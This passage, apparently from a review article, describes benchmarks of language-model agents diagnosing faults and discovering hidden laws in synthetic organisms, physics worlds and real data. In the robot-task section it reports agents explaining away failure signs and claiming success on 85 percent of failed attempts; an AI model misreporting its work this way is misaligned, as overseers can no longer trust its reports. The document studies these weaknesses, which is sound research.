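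People make the same kind of repair. The retailer's staff could restore the nightly total by typing in sales for the two shops that were not reporting, without ever learning about the update. Owkin's *Teaching AI with reinforcement learning in a “biology video game”* (2026), a report from a company that develops AI for drug discovery, describes how physicians long treated peptic ulcers with antacids and stress management. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium was responsible, and the chronic condition became curable with antibiotics. Antacids relieved the symptoms without removing the bacterium, which is partly why relief was poor evidence about the cause.

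*ACED-Bench* (2026) tests this difference by giving agents invented production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data center, in which output has fallen. Some controls act on the cause of the loss, others raise output without affecting the cause, and the rest do harm or have no effect. The benchmark assigns these roles at random, so agents can't rely on what they know about real greenhouses and have to experiment. In one of its nine causal structures, a control improves the reported outcome but not the true objective, just as editing a sales report would raise the reported total without increasing sales.

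### A worked example of a discriminating experiment

A small invented case shows what an agent has to do to get from a successful repair to a correct diagnosis. Suppose gene G1 activates gene G2, so that G2 always takes on the same activity as G1, and that G2 alone determines a phenotype:

phenotype = 0.3 + 0.5 × (activity of G2)

In a healthy organism, both genes have an activity of 0.4, so the phenotype is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, within its healthy range of 0.40 to 0.60. The agent measures 0.80. Two faults would produce that value. If G1 is locked high, at 1, G2 also rises to 1 and the phenotype is 0.80. If G2 itself is locked high, the phenotype is 0.80 regardless of G1's activity.

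Suppose dampening a gene halves its activity, even if the gene is locked. The agent can work out the result of each possible experiment under each fault:

| Experiment | If G1 is locked high | If G2 is locked high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Boost G1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dampen G2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Dampen G1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Dampening G2 repairs the organism under either fault. If an agent does this, sees the phenotype fall to 0.55 and reports that G2 was locked high, it has found a working repair but has no evidence that the fault was in G2 rather than G1. Dampening G1 would distinguish the two faults. If G1 is at fault, G2 comes down with it and the phenotype falls to 0.55, but if G2 is locked, the phenotype doesn't change.

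Say the agent dampens G1 and measures 0.57, with measurement noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result is 0.02 away from one prediction and 0.23 away from the other. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp((0.23² − 0.02²) ÷ (2 × 0.05²)) = exp(10.5),

or about 36,000 to 1 in favor of G1. By Bayes' theorem, the agent should multiply its prior odds by that number. A result of 0.57 after dampening G2 would give a ratio of exactly 1 and leave the odds where they were.

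The arithmetic is easy once the table exists. But to fill in the table, the agent needs to know that G1 drives G2, not the reverse, and has to trace each fault's effects through the network. In the real task, 20 genes interact, and the agent isn't told which genes drive which.

### Exploration, identifiability and missing evidence

To find out why the agents misdiagnosed organisms that they could repair, Gogleva and colleagues extended the data to 60 organisms, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, which gave 420 sessions across the seven models. They ruled out possible explanations one at a time.

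Too little exploration seems to explain only some of the missed diagnoses. It fits GPT-4o, which ran about seven experiments per session, tested a quarter of the genes and named the exact fault 7 percent of the time. Among the other models, however, testing more genes did not always lead to more correct diagnoses. GPT-5.1 tested 91 percent of the genes and diagnosed 15 percent of the organisms, whereas GPT-4.1 tested 40 percent of the genes and diagnosed 28 percent. Opus 4.6 tested every gene and still missed nearly half of the faults.

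The team also ran a conventional program, CausalSweep, that blocks and boosts genes systematically and is given the form of the equation above but not the weights. On the medium organisms, it predicted 93 percent of phenotypes correctly but scored 10 percent on diagnosis. Gogleva and colleagues take this as a sign that thorough experiments alone do not identify causes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the program's diagnosis score may depend heavily on its rule for naming a fault. It scored 0 on diagnosis for easy organisms and 55 percent for hard ones, where it beat every language model.

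The faults may also not have been identifiable. For each organism, the researchers simulated every possible fault and kept as rivals those that would produce phenotypes within 0.10 of the true fault's. They then simulated every available intervention under each rival, and counted an intervention as discriminating if its outcome would differ from that under the true fault by more than 0.10 in at least one phenotype.

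| Type of organism | Organisms | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No rival fault | 14 | 31% |
| Rivals that experiments can exclude | 39 | 30% |
| At least one rival that no experiment can exclude | 7 | 12% |

The fault was therefore identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms. In 39 organisms, there were rival explanations that experiments could rule out, and in 24 of those, a single experiment would have ruled out all of them. Unidentifiable faults explain a few of the failures, but agents also did badly when the fault was identifiable.

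For the 14 organisms without rivals, the untreated phenotypes already rule out every fault but one. The agents did no better on these than on the others, so confusion between two look-alike faults cannot fully explain their difficulty. To see that the untreated phenotypes exclude a fault, an agent must be able to work out what phenotypes that fault would have produced.

Agents came across discriminating evidence in 91 percent of the relevant sessions, but named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions. The remaining explanation, missing evidence, therefore can't account for most of the failures. The agents may well have found the evidence by accident. In organisms with rivals, an average of about 12 of the 63 possible single interventions were discriminating, so a dozen different interventions picked at random would include at least one of them more than 90 percent of the time.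 An agent that runs a discriminating experiment without knowing why it matters is likely to overlook the result.

In one session that Gogleva and colleagues traced in full, the agent wrongly diagnosed gene G008. Its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis had consistently favored the true fault, though none was decisive. Only after the diagnosis was final did the agent run, as its 22nd experiment, one of the four that would have been decisive. The diagnosis implied a reading of 0.79, but the experiment measured 0.60.

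### Testing the cause in both directions

The agent was far more likely to name the fault after it had pushed the true cause both up and down. It did so in 71 percent of those sessions, compared with 4 percent of sessions in which it had pushed the cause in only one direction.

Such a test could plausibly help because a gene that is locked high cannot go any higher. Boosting it changes nothing while blocking it changes a lot, and both results are needed to suggest a lock. They don't prove one, because in the worked example G2 gives the same two results whether it is locked or driven to its maximum by G1.

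The contrast is also only an association, because nobody randomly assigned agents to test in one direction or both. An agent that already suspects a gene will test it again, so the suspicion may produce both the second test and the correct diagnosis. Comparing the models gives some reason to think so. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of two-way testing, 0.43, and diagnosed 22 percent of the 60 organisms, while Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 0.20, and diagnosed 53 percent. A general habit of testing both ways evidently doesn't make a model good at diagnosis. Any sessions with a faulty signal would also count against one-way testing however carefully the agent worked, since an agent can switch a signal on but not off. To find out whether the habit itself helps, someone would have to require two-way testing in a random half of the sessions.

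### Which step of the reasoning fails

To locate the failure, Gogleva and colleagues replaced the experiments with written questions. Each question of the first type named two candidate faults, described one experiment, gave the reading each fault predicted, and reported the observed reading. The models had to say which fault the result supported, or that it was undetermined. On 69 questions where the result distinguished between the two faults, the models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time.

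In another version, the question also gave the model a working hypothesis, and the model had to say whether to keep it. When the evidence went against the hypothesis, the models revised it in 94 to 100 percent of cases. The wrong diagnoses are therefore unlikely to come from models keeping a hypothesis despite contrary evidence, at least when the prompt includes the comparison. When the hypothesis was correct, DeepSeek V3 still gave it up or doubted it about a quarter of the time.

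The models did much worse with results that supported neither fault. The researchers included 43 questions in which the two predictions differed by no more than 0.03, and the instructions warned that noise of up to 0.05 was common. The right answer was "undetermined", but the models gave it only 30 to 53 percent of the time and otherwise chose one of the faults. When they had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model. Scores changed by as much as 0.14 when the team repeated the test, so small differences between models mean little, but all seven models read too much into these results. In a real investigation, most results don't help decide between any given pair of rival hypotheses, and an agent that treats each one as evidence can end up abandoning a correct hypothesis.

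For the last set of questions, the models read the complete log of one real session for each of 43 organisms. A session typically had 22 experiments, and Opus 4.6 ran nearly all of them. Every log included at least one experiment, not marked as such, that distinguished the true fault from a rival. The easiest version of the questions named both faults and listed the result expected under each one for every experiment in the log. A harder version named the two faults but left out the expected results. In the hardest version, the model had to name the fault without being given any candidates.

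| Model | Predictions supplied | Model must derive predictions | No candidates given | In its own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

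The models were 88 to 100 percent accurate when given the predictions, so they could find the decisive line in a long record. Accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent when they had to derive the predictions themselves, and guessing would score 50 percent. The pattern held when the team replaced the logs with records of sessions run by Qwen 3.5.

This is the study's most informative result, but it leaves some questions open. The harder version omits the note about noise as well as the predictions, so the missing predictions may not account for the whole difference. The models also had at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for their answer, which is little room to work out two sets of predictions for 22 experiments. Qwen named the right fault out of dozens 77 percent of the time, so it should have done at least as well when choosing between two, but it scored only 53 percent. Perhaps the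 form of the question changed how it went about answering.

The last two columns show that poor experiments, as well as poor reasoning, contributed to the weaker agents' failures. GPT-4o named the fault in 9 percent of its own sessions, but in 37 percent of cases when it read logs from other models' sessions. Qwen went from 26 to 77 percent. Opus, which was mostly reading its own records, scored 58 percent both times.

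### Knowing the wiring

Gogleva and colleagues suggest that the models cannot derive the predictions because they lack a causal model of the organism and would have to build one from the log. If so, showing them how the parts are connected should help. Owkin's experiment is relevant because it showed the models the entire gene network, including the strength of every connection. A simulator changed one connection and let the network settle again. The model then had to identify the changed connection from how much each gene's activity had shifted.

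In half of the puzzles, the gene at the end of the altered connection changed the most, so picking the largest change was enough. In the other half, effects further downstream were larger than the change at the source. In one of these, the altered connection ran from G3 to G4, but the biggest shift, a fall of 20.5 percent, was in G1. An open model, Qwen3-32B, typically picked the gene with the biggest shift and solved about 10 percent of these harder puzzles. After Owkin trained it on 20,000 puzzles with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it solved 29 percent. Having the wiring was not enough for this fairly small model, which also had to trace effects through the network. Training improved that skill but left it far from reliable.

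Conversely, a model can answer questions about a system well without having worked out its causal structure. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents study randomly generated causal systems and graded both their answers to a task and the causal graphs they proposed. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting solved 92 percent of the tasks from observations alone. Its graphs scored 0.471 on F₁, which is 1 when a graph contains all of the true arrows and no others. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because the same observations often fit several graphs. Adding experiments improved the graphs. The agents also tended to stop too early, and a step that checked their conclusions for consistency reduced this problem.

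### Newer models and repairs that need the cause

The percentages for the synthetic organisms come from seven models that predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and that newer models have surpassed. Each model ran only one session per organism. The organisms are also simpler than living cells. For example, they always settle into a steady state, whereas real gene networks can oscillate. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that the failure rates carry over to real biology.

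Some evidence suggests that diagnosis is still a weak point in newer models. In *LEAF* (November 2026), language models controlled robots in tasks where a hidden cause had made the first attempt fail. New agents then started from the same failed attempts with different amounts of information. Telling them the hidden cause raised the share that recovered from 43 to 93 percent for Opus 5.5 and from 29 to 71 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Telling them the repair added little further improvement. These two models could carry out the repair but often could not work out what needed repairing. Sonnet 5.5 recovered in only 61 percent of runs even when it knew the cause, because it also made mistakes carrying out the repair.

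Agents repaired far more faults than they diagnosed in the synthetic organisms, but in the robot tasks, not knowing the cause held repair back. Differences between the systems probably explain this. When many genes affect each phenotype, an agent can push a reading back into range in many ways, and in these organisms at least one simple correction is guaranteed to exist. When few actions work, an agent without the right explanation is unlikely to find one. A high repair rate is therefore evidence of understanding only to the extent that agents who don't know the cause would fail to repair the system. Experimenters can check this by counting how many of the available interventions restore the system.

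Agents in the robot study also failed at an earlier stage. In two tasks where the signs of failure were hard to see, they noticed that something looked wrong but explained it away, and they claimed success on 85 percent of their failed attempts.

### Whether the agent notices

The study of synthetic organisms could not have revealed such failures of detection, because its instructions tell the agent that the organism has exactly one fault and which phenotype is abnormal. The diagnosis scores therefore measure how well an agent explains an anomaly that has been pointed out to it, not how often it would notice the fault unprompted or report one in a healthy organism.

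Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, tested both detection and explanation. Their framework, Elenchos, starts from a formal system, which is a set of exact rules for manipulating symbols, and gives the agent a counterpart whose rules may have been changed. The agent has to decide whether anything is different and, if so, which rules changed and how. Since the counterpart is sometimes identical to the original, an agent cannot do well by always reporting a change.

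One of the systems is the lambda-calculus, a minimal language in which all computation consists of applying functions to arguments. The expression (λx. x x) a means "take the pattern x x and put a wherever x stands", so it normally gives a a. If an altered system returns a x instead, anyone who knows the normal rule can see that something is wrong, but at least two changes would explain the result. The new rule might replace only the first x in a pattern, or never replace an x that comes directly after another symbol. Testing (λx. b x) a would distinguish them, because the first change gives b a and the second gives b x. As with the genes, the agent has to work out what each candidate rule implies before it can choose a useful test or learn anything from the result.

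Steiglechner and colleagues found that both leading and mid-range models often recognized that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. The models did substantially worse when several altered rules interacted, and they often identified only some of those rules. Such a partial answer is easy to mistake for a complete one because it correctly explains some of what the agent observed. Letting the models reason longer improved their results only modestly, though the researchers regard this finding as preliminary.

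## Experiments in which the anomaly requires a new theory

In the synthetic organisms, every possible explanation consisted of a gene or signal and a way it could fail, and the agents knew these terms before they began. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was harder to explain because the explanation required concepts that nobody had yet formed.

Li, Zheng and colleagues built a simulated world to test whether agents can form such concepts (*ULTRADISCOVERY*, October 2026). The agent first learns a theory that works, then meets anomalies that the theory cannot accommodate.

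### A theory that works at first

The world consists of five derelict spaceships whose machinery still runs. It contains 36 visible objects, including grazers that feed in tanks, printers, radio beacons, freight consignments and registry entries. Each round lasts 24 ticks, after which everything except the agent's notes resets. The agent has 200 actions. It can move, read an instrument, wait, or carry out one of five kinds of maintenance on an object. It receives readings but never a score or a hint. Late in every round, most activity stops on all five ships, and the agent has to explain why.

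The agent learns a theory in which every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. An introduction demonstrates five of the theory's predictions, which all match the instrument readings exactly. When the agent explores further, it can find an anomaly in each of five areas, and each anomaly has a tempting local explanation.

| Area | Anomaly | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
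| Feeding tanks | An extra grazer doesn't increase the number of feedings per tick | Food is limited |
| Printers | Two printers on different ships never run in the same tick | They share a power supply |
| Beacons | One beacon is silent exactly when a distant one answers | They share a radio channel |
| Freight | Relabeling one consignment releases an unrelated one | There is a hidden priority list |
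| Registry | The count of distinct objects is far below 36 | The registry merges some records |

Each local explanation fits every reading from its own area. An agent can hold several at once without giving up the theory it learned.

The hidden law is that several visible objects can be the same individual. Every object has a label that no instrument displays, and objects with the same label form one individual, wherever they are. An individual acts once per tick, and its objects take turns. Two printers with the same label therefore never run in the same tick, and an extra grazer adds no feeding if it belongs to an individual that already acts every tick. The registry counts individuals, not objects. Three kinds of maintenance change an object's label, which moves it to another individual. Late in each round, the ships' automatic maintenance changes labels until the 36 objects form only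 nine individuals. The stall occurs because at most nine objects can then act in any tick.

No other object shares a label with the five objects in the introduction. The theory is exactly true of those five, so repeating the introduction's tests would never reveal the theory's flaw.

Near the end of a run, the agent must predict three readings that will follow two maintenance acts it has not seen. In one case that Li and colleagues work through, both acts happen at tick 7. One gives a beacon the label of a freight consignment, and the other gives a feeding machine a label that two other objects already hold. The hidden law determines all three readings:

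- The feeding machine now gets one turn in three. It acts at ticks 7, 10 and 13, and its counter reads 12 at tick 13.
- The beacon and the consignment now alternate. The relabeling uses up their turn at tick 7, so the beacon first answers one tick later.
- The registry count falls from 20 to 19, because two individuals have become one. Automatic maintenance splits off an individual at tick 8, and at tick 13 it splits off one and merges another, so the count at tick 14 is 20.

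An agent that blames a shared radio channel for the beacons' silence has no reason to think freight matters, so it would probably get the second reading wrong even if its explanation fitted everything it had seen.

### Separating two difficulties

An agent could fail in this world because it never forms the idea of a shared individual or because it never combines evidence from different ships. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues varied the help agents received in a two-by-two design.

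The four conditions share the same hidden law and correct predictions, but differ in whether the agent is given the concepts and in how the evidence is presented. In the open conditions, the agent has to form the concepts itself. In the disclosed conditions, it receives a document explaining that hidden labels exist, that objects with equal labels are one individual, and that an individual acts once per tick. The document leaves out which objects share a label and which maintenance acts change which part of a label. When the evidence is distributed, the agent must read each instrument separately. When it is aligned, transcripts show readings from different areas side by side. One such comparison takes at least 12 actions using the instruments, but only one using a transcript.

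The researchers also defined 18 intermediate findings, such as that two particular printers never run together. An agent gets credit for a finding if a program finds the evidence in its log and a model judge finds the conclusion in its notes. The judge separately looks for three changes to the theory: rejecting the rule that every object is its own individual, postulating the hidden label, and rewriting the laws in new variables, such as an object's place in the order of turns.

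### Rejecting a theory without replacing it

Eleven models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, explored the world in a basic loop that kept their notes and history but gave no guidance. In the open conditions, a model rejected the taught rule in its notes in 46.1 percent of its runs on average. None of the models proposed the hidden label or rewrote the variables. In the hardest condition, which was open and had distributed evidence, the agents had the evidence for 5.0 findings on average but got credit for stating only 2.9.

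Rejecting a rule is easier than replacing it, since one clear counterexample refutes a general rule without indicating what should replace it. But most agents also lacked the evidence for a replacement. Each change to the theory rests on three findings from different areas, and only 7.8 percent of all runs produced any of the evidence from the freight area. Eight open runs collected all three findings behind a change. Three of them had the evidence for rejecting the rule, and all did so. The other five had the evidence for the hidden label or the new variables, but none made the change that its evidence supported. This difference suggests that agents have a specific difficulty constructing theories, though it comes from only eight runs.

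Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without requiring it to explore. They gave it, in a single prompt, the full record of a script that collects the readings needed for the final prediction in 39 actions. Sol did not predict all three readings correctly in any of the 30 cases, under any of the four conditions, so having the readings was not enough for this model. However, the script makes its own predictions with a program that already contains the hidden law, so its success doesn't prove that anyone could infer the law from the same record.

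Two runs on the same case failed in different ways. Gemini 3.6 Flash saw the registry count drop from 19 to 9 at the start of the stall and wrote that capacity had fallen below a critical threshold. It never tested this idea and left its remaining 131 actions unused. Sol was more careful. It saw the count rise by one after it fed a grazer, but withdrew its conclusion when it found the same rise in a round where it had done nothing. It then "culled" registry entries (the interface's term for one kind of maintenance) and compared the counts with an undisturbed round. Culling raised the count because it changed an entry's label and split it off as a separate individual. Sol concluded instead that the entries were bridges between components and that culling removed them. Its experiments were sound, but it described the results with the wrong concept, and its predictions were as wrong as Flash's.

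The researchers also tested three scaffolds with five of the models in the open conditions. The self-critique scaffold regularly uses a separate call to the model to summarize the best current explanation and its problems. The falsification scaffold keeps a list of rival explanations, each with a result that would refute it. The evolution scaffold generates variants of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit past events.

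| Added help | Extra findings, out of 18 | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed theory | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Aligned evidence | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Self-critique | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Falsification | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
| Evolution | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Disclosing the theory changed the agents' behavior far more than their results. With distributed evidence, the average number of interventions rose from 5.0 to 14.8 per run, but the agents gained only about one finding. Their notes now included an average of 2.22 of the three theory changes, but the agents had mostly repeated the document they were given, since only 3 of 261 disclosed runs collected the full evidence for any change. An agent that knows about hidden labels knows what kind of thing to test but still has to find out where to test it. Falsification similarly reduced the number of runs without any intervention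 from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the agents discovered little more.

Scaffolds that make an agent write its theory in a form a computer can run have done better on other problems. *Schema* (September 2026) describes an agent that writes programs to represent an unknown environment, checks them against everything it has observed, and uses them to plan experiments. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a collection of games with hidden rules. The agent in *EvoSCM* (September 2026) keeps a population of causal models, which can include unobserved factors, and revises them after each experiment. Its explanations were more accurate than those of the baseline agents. Both papers appeared before UltraDiscovery, and it is an open question whether their methods would help an agent discover the hidden label.

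### Stronger systems and larger budgets

Li and colleagues tested two stronger systems: Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Fable averaged 7.6 findings and Astra 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the other eleven models on the same cases. Fable rewrote the variables in 5 of its 8 open runs. Astra rejected the taught rule in all 8 of its open runs but never rewrote the variables. Neither system postulated the hidden label in an open run.

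No system predicted all three readings within 200 actions. Fable came closest in an open run, predicting 16, 1 and 21 when the correct values were 16, 1 and 20. It had listed 20 as an alternative for the third reading. The researchers replayed this case with 600 actions in each of the four conditions. Fable made one exact prediction, in the condition with both the disclosed theory and aligned evidence, and derived it from the order of turns and the changes of label. All predictions in the open conditions were wrong. Sol received 2,000 actions in the basic loop but gathered no new evidence between action 168 and its final prediction. It spent 92 percent of its actions waiting.

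The two stronger systems differ from the others in both model and software, so their lead can't be attributed to either alone. The results also come from a single invented world that no human volunteers have tried. If most scientists would also miss the hidden label within 200 actions, the failures reflect the difficulty of the puzzle more than a weakness specific to language models.

### Unfamiliar laws of motion

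Experiments in simulated physics worlds designed by other researchers show a similar pattern. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents in 22 worlds with unusual forces. The agents are told that the laws might differ from ours. In up to 16 rounds, an agent places particles, observes their motion and revises its account. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new motions. The agent passes if the program's error is below 10 percent of the natural variation in the motions and a model judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

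Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 21.7 and 36.4 percent. These were the strongest of the eleven models tested, though newer ones have since replaced them. Both failed consistently in worlds with hidden structure. In one such world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones, and neither model proposed invisible particles in any of its five runs. Opus instead strengthened the pull of the visible particles until its theory matched the motion at long range, much as an agent in UltraDiscovery might repair the taught theory. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

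GPT-5.5 often settled on a type of law early. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds, although its prediction errors continued to shrink, which Wiemann and colleagues interpret as adjusting numbers without rethinking the concept. In a world with three kinds of particle, GPT-5.5 did not try another kind of law even after four successive fits left the same large error. Opus improved with every increase in the number of rounds, but it ended only slightly ahead on explanations (0.61 to 0.59), so committing early hurt GPT-5.5 less than the contrast suggests. Opus also once stopped too soon, submitting a constant force after 2 of 16 rounds in a world where the force reverses direction over time. The researchers used Opus to classify both models' failures, so the failure counts may be biased.

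In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tested Gemini and GPT models for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The tests used five virtual worlds, each with about five rules that don't hold in the real world. Scores rose substantially in the six months up to the release of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in the causal world, but neither found more than three of five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scores are generous because they count the best of three runs and don't penalize false rules.

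### Overconfidence and early commitment

Rule-discovery games isolate the decision to stop looking for the rule. In a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, 15 models played a version of the card game Eleusis, in which a secret rule, such as "only red cards", determines which cards the game accepts. On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays a card, states its current hypothesis and confidence, and decides whether to make an official guess. A correct guess scores one point more than waiting a turn, and a wrong guess scores two points less, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

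Models that reported 80 percent confidence were often right only about 20 percent of the time. Part of this gap may arise because a correct guess ends the round, while a model can repeat a wrong hypothesis with high confidence for many turns. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best calibrated and eventually solved 97 percent of rounds, but it lost points by playing on for an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule. Most models lost more by guessing too soon than by waiting. Some also added needless conditions. When the rule was that ranks come in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 included it in its hypothesis but also restricted suits and allowed at most two cards per rank, even though the game had already accepted three nines. The restriction on suits would have wrongly excluded later cards.

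*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) examined how models test their hypotheses. Suppose the hidden rule is "animals" and the model sees three vertebrates. If it guesses "vertebrates" and tests a dog, a frog and a trout, the answer is yes, as it would be for any other vertebrates, so the model can't learn that its hypothesis is too narrow. It could find out by testing a bee, a spider and a worm. The agents in UltraDiscovery have the same problem if they test the taught theory only on the objects from the introduction.

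GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of 12 models, solved 75 percent of 100 games, and 27 percent of its tests were confirming. For models without extended reasoning, confirming tests made up between 66 and 82 percent of each model's tests, and the best of these models solved 41 percent of the games. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that more confirming tests were associated with failure even after controlling for differences between models, though a difficult game could cause both.

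Better testing probably helps more in this game than in UltraDiscovery because the game's right answer is an ordinary word. A model that learns that bees and spiders fit the rule will easily think of "animals". In UltraDiscovery, an agent that learns that two printers never run together has refuted the idea that they work independently, but it still has to come up with the idea of a shared individual.

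### Results from newer models

Prior knowledge can make an unfamiliar law harder to find. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) paired real scientific laws with altered versions that keep the same variables and units. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, had to recover the exact formula from four observations that the researchers chose.

| Source of the law | Original law recovered | Altered law recovered |
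|---|---|---|
| History of science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Papers from April to September 2026 | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The models had probably memorized the historical laws but not the recent ones, whose papers appeared after the models' training data ended. Their complete failure on altered historical laws therefore suggests that knowing the original formula interferes with finding the altered one. However, four observations may be enough to recognize a familiar formula but too few to identify an unfamiliar one. When the models could choose their own experiments, the best score on altered laws was 16.7 percent for the recent group and 1.7 percent for the historical group. This gap also suggests that prior knowledge interferes, though the altered historical laws may simply have been harder.

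The agents described above knew that they were looking for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore and report what they learned. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law differed from the real one. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law with adequate evidence in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

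Some agents noticed the anomaly but did not investigate it. In one room, a red ball that had stopped began to move again by itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash noted this and carried on with its planned tests. Astra dropped its plan, measured the delay and discovered that any push suspends a constant northward force for ten time units. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball switched colors when they collided, then switched back when they collided again. Either colliding balls exchange colors, or a collision turns red balls blue and blue balls red. To find out which, Astra collided two red balls. Both stayed red, so colliding balls exchange colors.

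Astra usually fell short because the law it proposed was incomplete. The judge found its reports well supported in 97.6 percent of runs but the law correct in only 19.0 percent. One report, for example, showed that the tested red balls attract each other but not how the force depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7 percent of runs but received no credit, because the judge found the evidence inadequate every time. The judge was GPT-6.1-Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra, the only successful model. No people checked its verdicts, so the gap between Astra and Opus may be smaller than the scores suggest.

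In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1 percent of reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. One model attributed a ball's longer roll to a low-friction tile, though the ball was already moving before each push. Raising Astra's limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help, because it stopped after about 40 turns under either limit. Telling it that the laws might differ and giving it a clue for each room raised its success rate to 28.6 percent.

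## Benchmarks built on real scientific data

Real datasets have gaps, uneven sampling and correlated variables, any of which can hide a cause or suggest a false one. Data from an invented world are tidier, but the experimenters know every cause, whereas the cause of an anomaly in real data is seldom certain. An evaluator could use the explanation in the paper that published the data, but other explanations may fit equally well, and a model that remembers the paper can repeat its explanation without analyzing the data.

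*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, October 2026) presents MechHypoBench, a benchmark designed to keep the complexity of real data while having a known answer. It takes a mechanism from a published paper and runs it on a dataset that other scientists collected independently.

### How MechHypoBench builds a task

Each task begins with a paper's claim about how a phenomenon arises. With help from a language model, the researchers turn the claim into a graph of processes and attach numerical functions to it, so that a program can calculate the outcome under any conditions. The program simplifies the reported mechanism and does not reconstruct the original experiment.

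The conditions have four roles. The driver is the factor under study, the context is a circumstance that may change the driver's effect, the history is earlier exposure, and the phase is the stage of the process. In a chemistry example, the driver is the concentration of a reactant, the context is the state of the catalyst's surface, the history is the catalyst's pretreatment, and the phase is the stage of the reaction. The response is selectivity, the share of the reacting material that becomes the desired product.

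The researchers label the columns of a real dataset with the same roles. The program reads the conditions in the dataset, calculates a response for them and adds noise. The conditions therefore keep their real gaps and correlations, but the responses are simulated and lack the errors of real instruments. Neutral labels replace the original terms to make recall harder.

The agent receives part of these observations, analyzes them with code and writes a hypothesis in its own words. The researchers withhold the rest and use it for matched comparisons, which are pairs of conditions that differ in only one role. Between the two conditions in a pair, the response may decrease, stay the same or increase.

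A separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives only the agent's hypothesis and a description of each comparison, and estimates how probable each direction would be if the hypothesis were true. The agent doesn't make these estimates itself because it could draw on patterns in the data that aren't part of its hypothesis.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, based on 244 papers and 150 datasets. The researchers graded each task's difficulty by how many errors a simple baseline, which considers each factor separately, makes in ten comparisons. It makes one to three errors on each of the 120 easy tasks and six to ten on each of the 180 hard ones, so the overall trends in a hard task usually lead to the wrong answer.

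### Scoring one comparison

Xie and colleagues calculate two scores. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which Terra assigns the highest probability to the true direction. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability Terra assigns to the true direction, so lower values are better.

Suppose that selectivity generally rises with concentration but falls with it on a fouled surface. One withheld comparison raises the concentration on a fouled surface, so the correct answer is a decrease. With invented probabilities, three hypotheses might score as follows:

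| Hypothesis | Decrease | No change | Increase | Agreement | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reactant raises selectivity on a clean surface, but on a fouled one it blocks the remaining active sites and lowers selectivity | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 |
| More reactant always raises selectivity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Concentration affects selectivity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.05 |

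The wrong hypothesis and the vague one get the same agreement score, but the log-likelihood penalty for the wrong one is almost three times as large. Assigning a probability of one third to each of the three directions would always give a penalty of ln 3, or about 1.10.

### Results

The researchers also had Terra read correct descriptions of the mechanism, mismatched descriptions and an empty text. The agents in this table worked without added skills (files of scientific guidance).

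| Text that Terra read | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | −ln p, easy | −ln p, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| Correct qualitative description | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.458 | 0.538 |
| Hypotheses by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.925 | 1.385 |
| Hypotheses by Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.499 | 1.882 |
| Mismatched description | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.916 | 3.146 |
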